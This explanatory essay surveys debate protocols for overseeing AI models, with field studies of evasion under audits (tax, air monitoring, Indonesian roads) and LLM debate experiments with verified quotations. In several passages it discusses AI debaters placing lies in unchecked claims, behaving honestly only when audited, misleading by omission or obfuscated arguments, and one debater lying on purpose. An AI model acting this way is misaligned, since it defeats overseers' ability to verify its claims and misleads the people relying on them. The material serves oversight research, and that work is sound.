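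If this worked for debate, it would deal with rarely checked claims almost completely. But the encoding has to cover the rules for judging a solution as well as the solution itself, so those rules must be mathematical. Researchers can ask a person for an answer, but they can't turn the person's judgment into an equation. Theorists treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that returns answers but whose workings are hidden. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite 1994 results showing that the theorem about random bits becomes false once computations can query an oracle.

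*How to Avoid Debate* identifies an exception. When the black box's answers follow a polynomial of modest degree, a verifier needs only one query, assuming the prover can't break standard cryptography. Any database can be encoded as such a polynomial, so the method might help check claims about what a large archive contains, provided someone trustworthy can answer queries to the encoded version.

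### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Debate doesn't need the encoding because an opponent points to the error. The prime-counting game did this by halving a range of numbers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same recursion to any computation that fits in limited memory. Alice states what the memory contained halfway through. If her final answer is wrong, either her midpoint doesn't follow from the start or her answer doesn't follow from the midpoint. Bob picks the faulty half, and they repeat the process on that half. For a computation of a million steps, 20 halvings leave the judge a single step to check, which a random check would have had a one-in-a-million chance of landing on.

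The "doubly-efficient" in their title refers to the work required of both the honest debater and the judge. For a task that takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to $T\log T$, which isn't much longer than the task itself takes. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with $T$. To train a model that drafts contracts, for example, a developer would show human raters a fixed number of sentences per contract, however long it was. The guarantee covers only reasoning that a person with enough patience could have checked in full.

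In this scheme, people judge only during training. After deployment, the two models still debate, but the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects. The scheme therefore relies on training to have already made honesty the winning strategy.

Recursion finds the false step in a long argument, which a random audit would almost certainly miss. But it requires Bob to know at every stage which half contains the error.

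### Questioning separate copies

Some lies depend on changing the story partway through. In the drug debate, a debater might count only hospital admissions as "serious side effects" when it gives the new drug's rate, then use a broader definition for the older drug. Each figure could pass a check under its own definition. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination, which lets a debater question a separate copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the exchange. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a developer can do this simply by deleting earlier messages from the model's context. The copy can't tailor its answer to an exchange it hasn't seen, so a debater's best way to avoid contradictions is to give answers that every copy would give.

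In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, this extends what debate can settle from the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (PSPACE) to a class that most theorists believe is much larger (NEXP). It also simplifies the doubly-efficient protocol. Alice writes out her entire reasoning, which may be far too long for anyone to read. Bob names one step and the earlier lines it depends on, and the judge reads only those.

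Cross-examination therefore catches false claims that can be detected only by comparing them with other claims, but not inventions that every copy of a model would repeat. If all copies report that the unfinished trial found a 30% benefit, they may agree only because they had the same training.

### Steps on which people disagree

Many disputes come down to a question that people answer differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat a human judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen person. At each step, Alice states the probability that such a person would say yes. If Bob thinks her figure is wrong, he stops the debate and human raters answer that one question. In one of their examples, a model reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out a study because it predicts that three quarters of raters would see a clear flaw in the study. If Bob objects, Alice wins only if the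 share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

This makes part of claim 9 in the drug debate checkable. A poll of specialists can show how many of them accept the blood marker as a fair stand-in for kidney failure, even though nobody can settle whether it is one. A debater would then have to report the division of opinion accurately instead of presenting one side as the consensus.

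The theorem requires that small errors in the individual probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. The average of a thousand answers meets this condition, but a conclusion that depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd or even doesn't, because changing one answer reverses it. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which an error in the individual probabilities can grow on its way to the conclusion. The number of human answers needed is proportional to $K^2$, regardless of the length of the argument.

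The published protocol collects $192\,(150K)^2\log 100$ answers to the disputed question. This number doesn't grow, but it is large, about 20 million when $K=1$. With that many answers, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and raising that percentage requires repeating the debate. Proofs of this kind are seldom optimized for small constants, and a practical version would surely need far fewer answers, but the theorem wouldn't cover it.

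### Committing to answers before the draw

All the methods above that consult human judgment as a black box need an opponent who can find the error. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, July 2026) removes the opponent. A single prover has to convince a verifier who can ask people only a few questions.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that this can't work for every computation. To see why, suppose a conclusion depends on every one of 10,000 human judgments, and the judgments follow no pattern. A prover can then falsify any one of them, and the verifier's chance of finding the false one is only as large as the share of judgments it checks.

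Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore assume robustness. A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the human answers is wrong. To reach a false conclusion, a prover must falsify more than that share, so the verifier is back in the case where 29 draws were enough. They argue that the assumption is natural because people make mistakes anyway, and a conclusion that a few mistakes could reverse wouldn't mean much. A developer might also make a computation more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people.

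The prover first carries out the whole task, predicting each human answer and recording every question and answer. It then sends the verifier a hash of this record, a short string that fixes the record's contents because finding another record with the same hash is computationally infeasible. Next, it uses a standard cryptographic method to prove that it knows a record that matches the hash and leads to the claimed conclusion. The verifier draws $2/\varepsilon$ positions at random only after this proof. The prover reveals the entries at those positions, and the verifier asks people the same questions.

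With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, the verifier asks 20 questions, whether the task involved a thousand judgments or a million. If more than 10% of the answers are false, the chance that all 20 questions miss them is at most about 12%. The theorem guarantees only that a false conclusion passes at most half the time, but repeating the protocol lowers that rate.

The prover must commit to the hash before the verifier draws positions, as with the frozen transcripts in the previous section. Without the hash, the prover could wait to see which positions the verifier drew, answer those truthfully, and adjust the rest of the record to preserve its conclusion.

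Hashes bind only provers with limited computing power. The protocol uses checksums against an unlimited prover, but this is difficult when questions depend on earlier answers. For instance, whether to ask about a trial's dropout rate may depend on whether raters considered the trial sound. Robustness protects the final conclusion from a few wrong answers, but not the list of follow-up questions. A prover could keep several slightly different versions of its early answers and choose among them later. To prevent this, it must send a checksum for each layer of questions and answers at the start. The checksum is long enough that no two lists close to the correct one share it, so the prover can use only one version. This requires more human questions, roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and the checksums grow with the task.

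The result lets an auditor reach rarely checked claims without relying on an opponent, as long as a liar needs many of them. That condition is stricter than it may look. Chen, Kalai and Xi motivate their work with a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who mention companies and governments that lost millions over misplaced commas. One bad passage makes the claim "every passage is correct" false, so a liar needs only one. With 20 questions, a verifier can usually tell a sound contract from one with more than a tenth of its passages wrong, but not from one with a single wrong comma.

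The guarantee also covers only the conclusion, so a prover with a true conclusion could falsify a few answers along the way and would probably escape detection. The verifier needs a full description of the computation, including which questions to ask, and no such description exists for a debate about a new drug. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave to future work both tasks that nobody can specify and experiments to find out which realistic tasks are robust.

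### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

An auditor may want to choose each check based on the last one and stop once it has seen enough. The sampling formula doesn't cover this because it applies only to a fixed number of draws from a fixed pool. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a rule for checking this way.

In their setting, a person reviews a claim that a language model defends. The review starts with an evidence score of 1. Let $q$ be an upper limit on the chance that a correctly executed check passes when the claim is false, and let $c$ be a lower limit on the chance that the person executes the check correctly. Each passed check multiplies the score by $1/\bar q$, where

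$$\bar q = 1-c\,(1-q).$$

The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. For a 5% chance, the score has to reach 20.

The rule works no matter how the model adapts its answers. If the claim is false, each check passes with probability at most $\bar q$. A pass multiplies the score by $1/\bar q$ and a failure sets it to zero, so a check can't raise the score on average. The same mathematics applies to a gambler who starts with one dollar and places only bets that are fair or worse. The gambler's chance of ever holding 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, regardless of the order of the bets or when the gambler plans to stop.

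Zhang and colleagues illustrate the rule with an organiser who checks a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement in advance, such as no overlap between two sessions with the same speaker, and checks one at random in each round. With 20 requirements, a schedule with a conflict fails a random check at least 5% of the time. To be accepted, the schedule must pass 59 checks if the organiser never makes a mistake, or 62 if the organiser is 95% reliable.

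The mistakes that make the three extra checks necessary can also cause true claims to be rejected, because any failure ends the review. With a 95% reliable organiser, the theory guarantees a conflict-free schedule only a 4% chance of surviving 62 rounds, even if the model always answers well. The real chance could be much higher, since a mistake doesn't always turn a pass into a failure. The rule works better when each check is more likely to catch an error. In a matrix multiplication example, each check catches an error at least half the time, so five checks limit false acceptances to about 3.3%, while a true product passes at least 91% of the time. These figures assume certain levels of human reliability, and the paper's simulations use language models in place of people.

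Zhang and colleagues also let the reviewer pursue suspicious entries, provided every round keeps a fixed probability of a random check, like an audit floor. The reviewer can then investigate claims that start to look doubtful only during the conversation, without undermining the error bound. If the probability of a random check is one half, the error-free organiser needs 119 passed checks instead of 59, because the follow-up questions are not guaranteed to provide evidence. For an uncheckable claim, however, $q$ and $\bar q$ are both 1, so no number of questions about the manufacturer's internal findings would change the score.

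### Flaws that neither debater can find

Recursion fails when Bob knows that Alice is wrong but not where. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. Alice says it is prime because it has no prime factor below some value $X$ and none from $X$ upwards. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so Bob knows that one of her two statements is probably false. To tell which, he would have to know roughly where a factor lies. If he could keep doing this for narrower ranges, he could factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. But in the prime-counting game, he could count the primes in each half himself.

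This is an obfuscated argument. Bob could pick a half at random, but he would be right at every stage of a 20-stage dispute only about once in a million attempts. He also can't just tell the judge that a flaw must exist somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, honest argument, and the judge could hardly tell the two cases apart.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by covering only arguments that the honest debater can work through in full, which excludes any conclusion that a model reaches by a shortcut it can't spell out. In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, in which Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true and doesn't have to name the false one. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, this avoids obfuscated arguments for problems that can be broken into sub-claims so that small errors in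 them don't overturn the conclusion. But the guarantee holds only on average, so it allows dishonest answers to a small share of questions. Bob's winning reply may also depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways, which probably makes it harder to learn through training.

### Ruling out fragile arguments

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* covers the same class of problems without either weakness. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states which are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or draw one sub-claim at random for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the remaining sub-claim.

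Suppose Alice has to show that most published papers on a question support a certain statistical assumption, and she says that two thirds of them do. If the majority claim is false, she must have wrongly listed at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting the assumption. That is at least a quarter of her list, so a paper drawn at random from the list has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her. If she had said that 50 of 99 papers supported the assumption, a single false entry would reverse the majority, and she would lose for making so fragile an argument.

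For other kinds of argument, Bob solves an optimisation problem. He gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn Alice's conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Among all such weightings, he picks the one with the smallest sum, $\rho$, and draws sub-claims in proportion to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false sub-claims must form such a set, so Bob's chance of drawing one is at least $1/\rho$. $\rho$ is called the fractional block sensitivity. It is about 4 for the two-thirds majority and $n$ for an argument that needs all of its $n$ sub-claims to be true. A computation that is 10% robust in the sense of *How to Avoid Debate* has a $\rho$ of at most 10.

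Over $h$ rounds, the chance of exposing a false conclusion is at least $\rho^{-h}$. With $\rho=4$ and three rounds, that is at least one debate in 64. Repeating the debate 191 times, with one human judgment each time, raises the chance to 95%. If every claim had 99 sub-claims, a full check would take about 970,000 judgments. A matching lower bound shows that no method that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. If every stage of the argument has a sensitivity of at least 4, any such method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 human judgments.

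Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her sub-claims. He doesn't need to know where the flaw is, so she gains nothing by hiding it from him. This makes it possible to deal with some of the rarely checked claims that an opponent can't identify as false, which neither recursion nor an opponent's nominations could do.

The limit on $\rho$ also rules out honest arguments that need many sub-claims to be true at once. In the drug debate, suppose the drug counts as safe only if each of 20 serious side effects is rare. That argument has a $\rho$ of 20, so if the limit is 4, a debater who knows that all 20 are rare would still lose with it. The developer could allow a higher $\rho$, but exposing a false conclusion would then take more debates. Everyone also has to agree at the start on how sub-claims combine, and a human has to be able to verify that Alice's breakdown is fair.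 If Alice could choose which papers counted, she could add weak ones that supported her side until the majority favored safety.

### The last human judgment

Each of these debate protocols reduces a large question to a small one that a person answers. The theorems assume that this answer, or the distribution of people's answers, is correct. If people are wrong about the small question, the theorems still hold, but they guarantee the conclusion that follows from the mistaken answers.

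Scattered mistakes do limited harm, because the conclusion of a robust computation stays the same if people are wrong about fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a debater has some control over where a dispute ends. Suppose people misjudge 1% of all questions, but Alice can break down her claims so that half of her debates end on one of those questions. Bob then fails to expose her in half of the debates where he would otherwise have succeeded. A rater's average accuracy on ordinary questions would not reveal this. Zhang and colleagues require error limits that hold for any answer the model might give, which avoids the problem in theory. In practice, someone would have to show that the limits hold for answers a model has chosen in order to mislead.

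Even a judge who never makes mistakes can't check claims 7 and 8 of the drug debate. If the dispute narrows to what an unpublished trial found, the judge has nothing to compare the claim with.

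## Field evidence: what people do when they know which records get checked

The theory assumes that a liar puts its falsehoods where checks are least likely to expose them. Whether people do this is hard to observe, because an auditor's records normally describe only what the auditor examined. Studies in Denmark, the United States and Indonesia used a second measure of misconduct that also covered records outside the usual checks. Their results support the theory, though the effects ranged from barely measurable to very large.

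### Income that employers report

Danish employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax agency. If a taxpayer leaves out part of a salary, the agency can find the gap by comparing two numbers. For other income, such as the profits of a small business, the agency often has only the figures the taxpayer reports unless it does an audit. The same tax return can contain some lines the agency checks every year and others it seldom checks.

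Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, measured evasion on both third-party-reported and self-reported income. Inspectors thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers. Evasion was well under 1% of third-party-reported income but roughly 40% of self-reported income. The following year, the tax agency sent a random selection of taxpayers letters warning of an audit. The letters increased self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, where there was almost no evasion to correct.

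Because third parties report most Danish income, evasion was low overall. The paper's results suggest that taxpayers who don't cheat are mostly unable to cheat rather than unwilling. Similarly, if most of a debater's claims are published figures, a low overall rate of false claims doesn't show whether it is unwilling to lie or unable to.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Business owners may differ from employees in their willingness to cheat, so the type of income may not explain the whole gap. The inspectors also found only evasion that left a trace, and even a thorough audit could miss a cash payment that nobody recorded. The 40% figure is therefore probably too low, because it covers income the agency could have checked but seldom did, and misses much of the income that no inspector could have found.

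### Cleaner air every sixth day

Air monitoring in the United States is closer to the case of a debater that behaves well only in audited episodes. Under the Clean Air Act, counties must keep fine particles below a legal limit. Because filter-based monitors need a lot of manual work, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure only one day in six. It publishes the calendar of monitoring days before each year begins.

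Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to compare pollution around 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on the five days in every six when monitors were off, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The satellite passed only once each morning and measured the whole column of air, not just the air people breathe. However, the gap did not appear around sites that measured every day, or around sites that followed the same calendar for pollutants with no legal limit. It also disappeared when a site closed, even though the EPA's calendar still marked the same days.

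The 1.6% gap is an average over counties with very different incentives to cheat. The gap was over 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the level of the annual standard, and it disappeared when pollution had been far below the standard. The monitors were therefore most misleading in the counties closest to breaking the law. A debater might similarly save its lies for debates it is about to lose, in which case an audit of typical debates would find very few.

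Local governments are part of the explanation, because they face penalties if their county fails. They can issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 warnings and found that a government was about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitoring day. This increase amounts to only about 100 warnings, so other behaviour must explain most of the gap. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which run at roughly 60% of capacity and so can move production between days. Doing this would be much more expensive for coal power plants, which often run around the clock.

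Pollution didn't seem to move from monitored days to unmonitored ones. After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored and hardly changed on the others. The checks had made one day in six cleaner and had little effect on the rest. Spot-checks could similarly make a debater honest in audited debates without making it less honest in others. The developer might then mistake the audited debates for typical ones.

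More frequent checks seemed to help. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the EPA didn't assign schedules at random, and Zou still found a response at some of these sites when they were far from any daily monitor. He warns that a random schedule drawn at the start of the year might not help, since local governments could pass the dates on to polluters, and that short notice would make the field and laboratory work difficult. An auditor of AI debates can avoid both problems by drawing its sample after the debate has ended.

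### Keeping a record out of the sample

Someone who knows what an auditor will check can also interfere with the sample. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American air monitors for shutdowns that seemed strategically timed. Many of these monitors belong to the local governments that would face penalties for bad readings. The researchers found clusters of monitors with suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

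Schools have a similar opportunity when their ratings depend on test scores, because a pupil who is suspended during the test can't lower the school's average. Figlio (2005), in *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, examined 41,803 incidents in which a school suspended two pupils. Throughout the year, schools on average gave the pupil with lower test scores a longer suspension, but the difference grew substantially during the testing period, and only in the grades that took the test.

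A debater can keep a claim out of an audit by citing a source that nobody can open, or by hinting at a falsehood so that whoever divides the debate into claims doesn't list it. If the auditor drops every inconclusive check and draws another claim, the debater faces no penalty for these tactics. Counting an inconclusive check as a partial failure would discourage them, but it would also penalise honest debaters who rely on obscure sources.

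### Village roads that lacked rock and sand

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build gravel roads with government money. Each village normally had a 4% chance of an audit. Olken randomly chose some villages to be told before construction began that they were certain to be audited. The government's audit agency later wrote to tell them what the auditors would cover.

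To find out how much money went missing, Olken sent his own engineers to every village after the work was finished. They dug core samples to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel each road contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some material is always lost, even in honest construction, so Olken also built four short test roads to measure normal losses. In the villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of reported spending was missing. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* reports that 19.2% was missing in the villages that expected an audit.

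Even where audits were rare, villages hid almost all of the missing money by overstating how many loads of rock they had bought, while reporting the true price per load. Anyone can ask a supplier about the price, but checking the quantity means digging up the road. An audit-aware debater in the kidney-drug debate would likewise report journal figures accurately and misreport unpublished findings, which are harder to check.

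The auditors didn't ask who had worked on the road. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have a paid job on the project, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. The average for all households was 30%. Officials may have used the jobs to replace some of what they could no longer steal. Olken treats this as only suggestive, because a manager worried about an audit might also hire relatives he trusts to work hard. But relatives of officials were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs too, which fits favouritism better.

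If this was displacement, it was partial, because the audited roads still received more material. A spot-check that moves some lies into claims no auditor examines could likewise reduce total harm, depending on how useful the replacement lies are. An official probably gains less from hiring a cousin than from stealing a truckload of rock, but an invented interim trial result might persuade a judge better than a false published figure.

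Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain, which shows that a high audit probability achieves little when detection or penalties are weak. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly poor paperwork, such as a purchase without a receipt, which rarely proves theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted. Missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years. These heads had more to lose from bad findings because voters could punish them at the polls.

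Olken also sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, to encourage villagers to monitor the projects. The invitations reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, perhaps because workers have a personal stake in their pay, while each villager can leave checking the materials to others. An opponent in a debate may be just as selective, challenging only the false claims that could make it lose. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) built on the same experiment in a later analysis, also titled *Monitoring Corruption*, and found that the villagers' efforts substantially reduced missing spending, but only where there was no government audit.

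So spot-checks might lead opponents to challenge fewer claims. An opponent with limited words might leave a doubtful statistic to the auditor and use the space for its own case. The effect is probably smaller in debate than in a village, because a successful refutation helps the opponent win, while a villager who exposes theft gains only a small share of the benefit of a better road.

### When to announce what will be checked

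The EPA's calendar and the Indonesian audit letters both told people in advance what inspectors would examine. Lazear (2006) argued in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* that announcing checks is sometimes better than keeping them secret. If there are too few police to patrol every road and drivers don't know where they are, the risk of being caught on any stretch may be too small to slow anyone down. Announcing the locations at least makes drivers slow down there. With enough police, secrecy works better because the risk is high enough to deter speeding everywhere.

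An auditor of AI debates faces the same choice between secret and announced checks. A debater gains by lying unless the average penalty, counting the lies that go unchecked, exceeds the benefit of the lie. So if all claims are equally tempting to lie about, secret random checks deter either every lie or none. When they deter none, the auditor could do better by announcing which claims it will check, provided the penalty for a caught lie exceeds the benefit.

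In the drug debate, leaving aside the four uncheckable claims, an auditor can check two of the six published figures. The checks never miss a false claim, and the penalty is 1. If the auditor picks the two figures by secret draw, each has a one-in-three chance of being checked. When a lie gains 0.2, this deters lies about all six figures, whereas announcing which two will be checked would deter lies about only those two. When a lie gains 0.45, the secret draw deters none. The auditor can then protect more than two figures by announcing that both checks will fall within a particular group of four, without saying which two it will check. Each figure in the group then has a one-in-two chance of being checked, which makes lying about any of them unprofitable.

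Lazear, writing mainly about schools, concluded that pupils who find learning hard do best when they know exactly what a test will cover, while abler pupils do better with a vaguer standard. Debaters differ in a similar way, because the one assigned the wrong answer probably gains more from lying. Suppose it gains 0.45 from each lie and its opponent gains 0.2. Drawing the checks secretly from all six figures keeps the opponent honest, but the wrong side still gains by lying about every figure. Announcing which four figures the checks will come from stops both debaters from lying about those four but lets both lie about the other two. The auditor can't tailor the rule to each debater because it doesn't know which side is wrong.

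The argument changes if a debater can tell only a limited number of lies. Drivers who slow down on one stretch don't usually have to speed on another, but a word limit, or the difficulty of keeping more lies consistent, may limit a debater to two lies. If the auditor announces a group of four figures, such a debater can put both lies in the other two figures, so the number of lies doesn't fall. An announcement reduces lying only when the debater would otherwise tell more lies than the remaining claims can hold. With claims 7 to 10 back in the debate, those claims alone can hold both lies, and the debater could move them there under a secret audit as well.

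Announcing which claims will be checked can still affect how much harm the lies do. If the auditor checks the figures that judges rely on most, a debater with two lies to tell has to use them on less persuasive points.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) showed in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that police who want to minimise crime may do best with short periods of intense surveillance at random times. But a visible crackdown gives a debater in training a reliable cue, which could teach it to be honest only when audited. Announcing which topics will be checked carries the same risk. Drivers can also learn to slow down only for the police. The police would still count safe driving on the patrolled roads as a success, but a developer needs the model to be honest after the audits have stopped.

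### Lawyers' accounts and debaters' quotations

Lawyers face both random checks and challenges from opponents, though for different kinds of conduct. According to the New Jersey State Bar Association's *Surviving a Random Audit in 2025*, every practising lawyer in the state must keep a trust account for clients' money and a business account, and is subject to random audits. Auditors check, for example, that lawyers promptly withdraw earned fees from the trust account and never keep the interest on it (New Jersey Office of Attorney Ethics, *The Random Audit Program*, 2025).

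In 2019, the New Jersey Office of Attorney Ethics randomly audited 556 law firms, and 14 lawyers were disciplined as a result, including four who lost their right to practise. There were 582 audits and 11 disciplined lawyers in 2018, and 389 audits and eight disciplined lawyers in 2014. Across the three years, about one lawyer was disciplined for every 46 audits. A separate programme, which notifies the state of overdrafts on trust accounts, led to discipline for 41 lawyers in the same years, compared with 33 from the random audits. As in Denmark, routine reports caught a good deal without anyone choosing whom to inspect.

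These audits don't cover what lawyers tell a court. New Jersey could not easily sample courtroom statements, because an auditor can establish whether a bank balance is correct, but whether a statement breaks the usual candour rule depends on what the lawyer knew. False statements in court usually go unchallenged unless an opponent or a judge notices them and objects. Nobody measured misconduct outside the accounts, so the New Jersey figures can't show whether audits push it elsewhere. There is little reason to expect that they do, because misquoting a precedent doesn't get a lawyer what taking a client's money would. A debater can much more easily replace one false claim with another, since all its claims help to win the same verdict.

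Competitive debating, in which students argue before a judge, offers an illustration but no data. In American policy debate, speakers read out passages from published sources, and the other team can ask to see them. A team can lose the round for fabricating a quotation. But debaters also write a one-line summary to introduce each passage, and the summary may claim far more than the passage supports, which debaters call power-tagging. For example, a study that found a slower decline in some patients might be summarized as "the drug prevents kidney failure". Checking the source would confirm every quoted word, so the opponent has to argue that the summary doesn't follow from the passage, and the judge has to decide.

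### From people to trained models

The field studies probably understate how precisely a trained debater could adapt to an audit. Each village in Olken's experiment built one road, while a model may go through many thousands of debates and receive a reward for each. The factories near Zou's monitors had to reorganise production to exploit the monitoring schedule, which some could do far more cheaply than others, whereas a language model can write a false sentence as easily as a true one.

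People also refrain from cheating for reasons unrelated to audits. Many would feel guilty about stealing from their village, and a lawyer caught lying may lose clients for years. A model has no career to protect, though earlier training may have given it a habit of accuracy that has a similar effect. Rewards for winning could gradually weaken that habit.

People may adapt faster than models in one respect, because they can respond to the threat of a penalty. Missing spending fell just as much in villages where auditors came only after the road was finished as in villages where they also came during construction, so the threat alone seems to have been enough. A model in training learns mainly from penalties it has already received. A severe but very rare punishment can frighten a taxpayer who has only heard of it, but a check that never occurs during a training run can't change the model's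 behaviour. Developers therefore can't rely on very rare checks with enormous penalties, even if the average penalty is high enough in theory.

Developers could test for displacement in AI debate much as Olken did with engineers and Zou did with a satellite. No official faced a penalty based on those measurements, and the villagers didn't hear about the engineering survey until the surveyors arrived. A developer could likewise set aside some topics on which it has good evidence, never penalise false claims about them, and compare the rate of false claims there with the rate on audited topics. It could also copy the test with closed monitoring sites by ending checks on one topic partway through training and seeing whether false claims about it become more common.

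## Debate experiments: checked quotations and unchecked inferences

Debate researchers have mostly measured whether the judge picks the right answer, not how many false claims the debaters make. Their experiments therefore give little direct evidence of where debaters lie once somebody starts checking. In the two most useful studies, from 2023 and 2024, debaters could quote from a text and a system confirmed the quotations, but nobody verified the arguments they made in their own words.

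### What an exact match leaves open

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, language models debated questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, in three rounds of up to 150 words each. The debaters tagged their quotations, and a program checked whether each one appeared word for word in the story, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow.

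The quotation check catches almost every invented quotation, but it does not cover anything else a debater writes.

A verified quotation can still mislead. A debater can quote "the captain lied" from a sentence in which someone refuses to believe it. Because the program ignores punctuation, a character's question can pass as a statement. One sample argument in the paper quotes a narrator who "wasn't buying it, even if I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually" as evidence that he doesn't admire a suspected impostor. An opponent could quote only the words about cleverness as evidence of admiration, and the program would give both quotations the same label. The judge still has to work out what each one implies. Student debating has a similar problem, because a one-line summary can overstate a genuine passage.

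The paper also compared three versions of the debate, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. In one version, debaters could only argue in their own words. In another they could only quote, and in the third they could do both. The judge was least accurate when debaters couldn't quote, which the paper attributes to the wrong side being able to lie more easily. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, so letting them add their own words helped the wrong side more than the right one.

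That fits the idea that the wrong side misleads the judge through unchecked text. But the comparison changed what debaters could say, not how likely anyone was to check it. Debaters limited to quotations couldn't lie in their own words, while banning quotations removed the debaters' evidence as well as the check.

### How debaters and judges responded to the labels

Stronger debaters invented fewer quotations. Most of GPT-4-Turbo's quotations matched the story, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1 more often quoted passages that weren't in it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* also reports that debaters used more verified quotations when the researchers kept only the best of several drafts, which had an effect similar to a small amount of training. A model wrote up to 32 drafts of an argument, the program labelled their quotations, and a second model, prompted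 much like the judge, picked the most persuasive draft. The second model could see the labels, which probably put drafts with invented quotations at a disadvantage.

So debaters' output can adapt to a check. The paper doesn't establish whether the lies moved elsewhere, because it counted quotations but not false statements in the text around them. It also broke down its counts by debater strength rather than by side, so they don't show how many invented quotations came from debaters arguing for the wrong answer.

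With its first instructions, the AI judge believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. Changing the quotations' labels in debates about 150 questions made no difference to the judge's accuracy. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to stress the labels. After that, marking the wrong side's quotations as unverified raised accuracy, and marking the right side's lowered it.

Under the first instructions, a debater could have invented sources without consequence, even though a program checked every one. A penalty applied separately from the verdict avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on the judge reading the label. After the relabelling, when the judge trusted the labels, a false alarm on a genuine quotation could lose the debate for the side with the right answer.

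### Evidence that the judge never saw

A debater can mislead using only genuine quotations if it leaves out the ones that would refute its case. This is easiest without an opponent, so researchers compare debate with a setup called consultancy. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions.

Human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to extract key evidence from the adviser. Advisers with the wrong answer quoted passages that seemed to support it and avoided passages that would have disproved it. When judges asked for contrary evidence, they often didn't get it, and then couldn't tell whether the adviser was hiding it or had none. Of the 16 judges who answered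 a survey, 13 said they mostly relied on quotations, so a debater who chooses quotations well can have considerable influence over them.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had found a similar pattern with people as debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 74% of consultancies and 84% of debates. In 52% of the consultancy errors, a dishonest adviser never gave the judge the key evidence. In 46% of the debate errors, the debater with the right answer failed to present important evidence from the story. There were only about two dozen errors of each kind, so the last two percentages are rough. Judges saw just 3.5% of the story in an average debate, so they depended heavily on somebody showing them the right passage.

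A spot-check can't catch deception by omission, because every claim it samples is true. To detect an omission, an auditor has to search the whole source for anything that would change the conclusion, which takes far more work than verifying one sentence. In the drug debate, the auditor would have to check whether the drug's advocate had left out a trial that found no benefit. An opponent who knows about the trial can mention it. If penalties make false claims riskier, debaters may well turn to omissions instead, and the opponent would then be the main protection.

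In the 2023 study, debaters with the right answer also sometimes made false claims. Judges usually ruled strongly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, though nobody had told them to punish lies heavily. In about two of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had been caught saying something false. At least one debater with the right answer lied on purpose, thinking it the better tactic. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a false claim as proof that the debater's answer is wrong.

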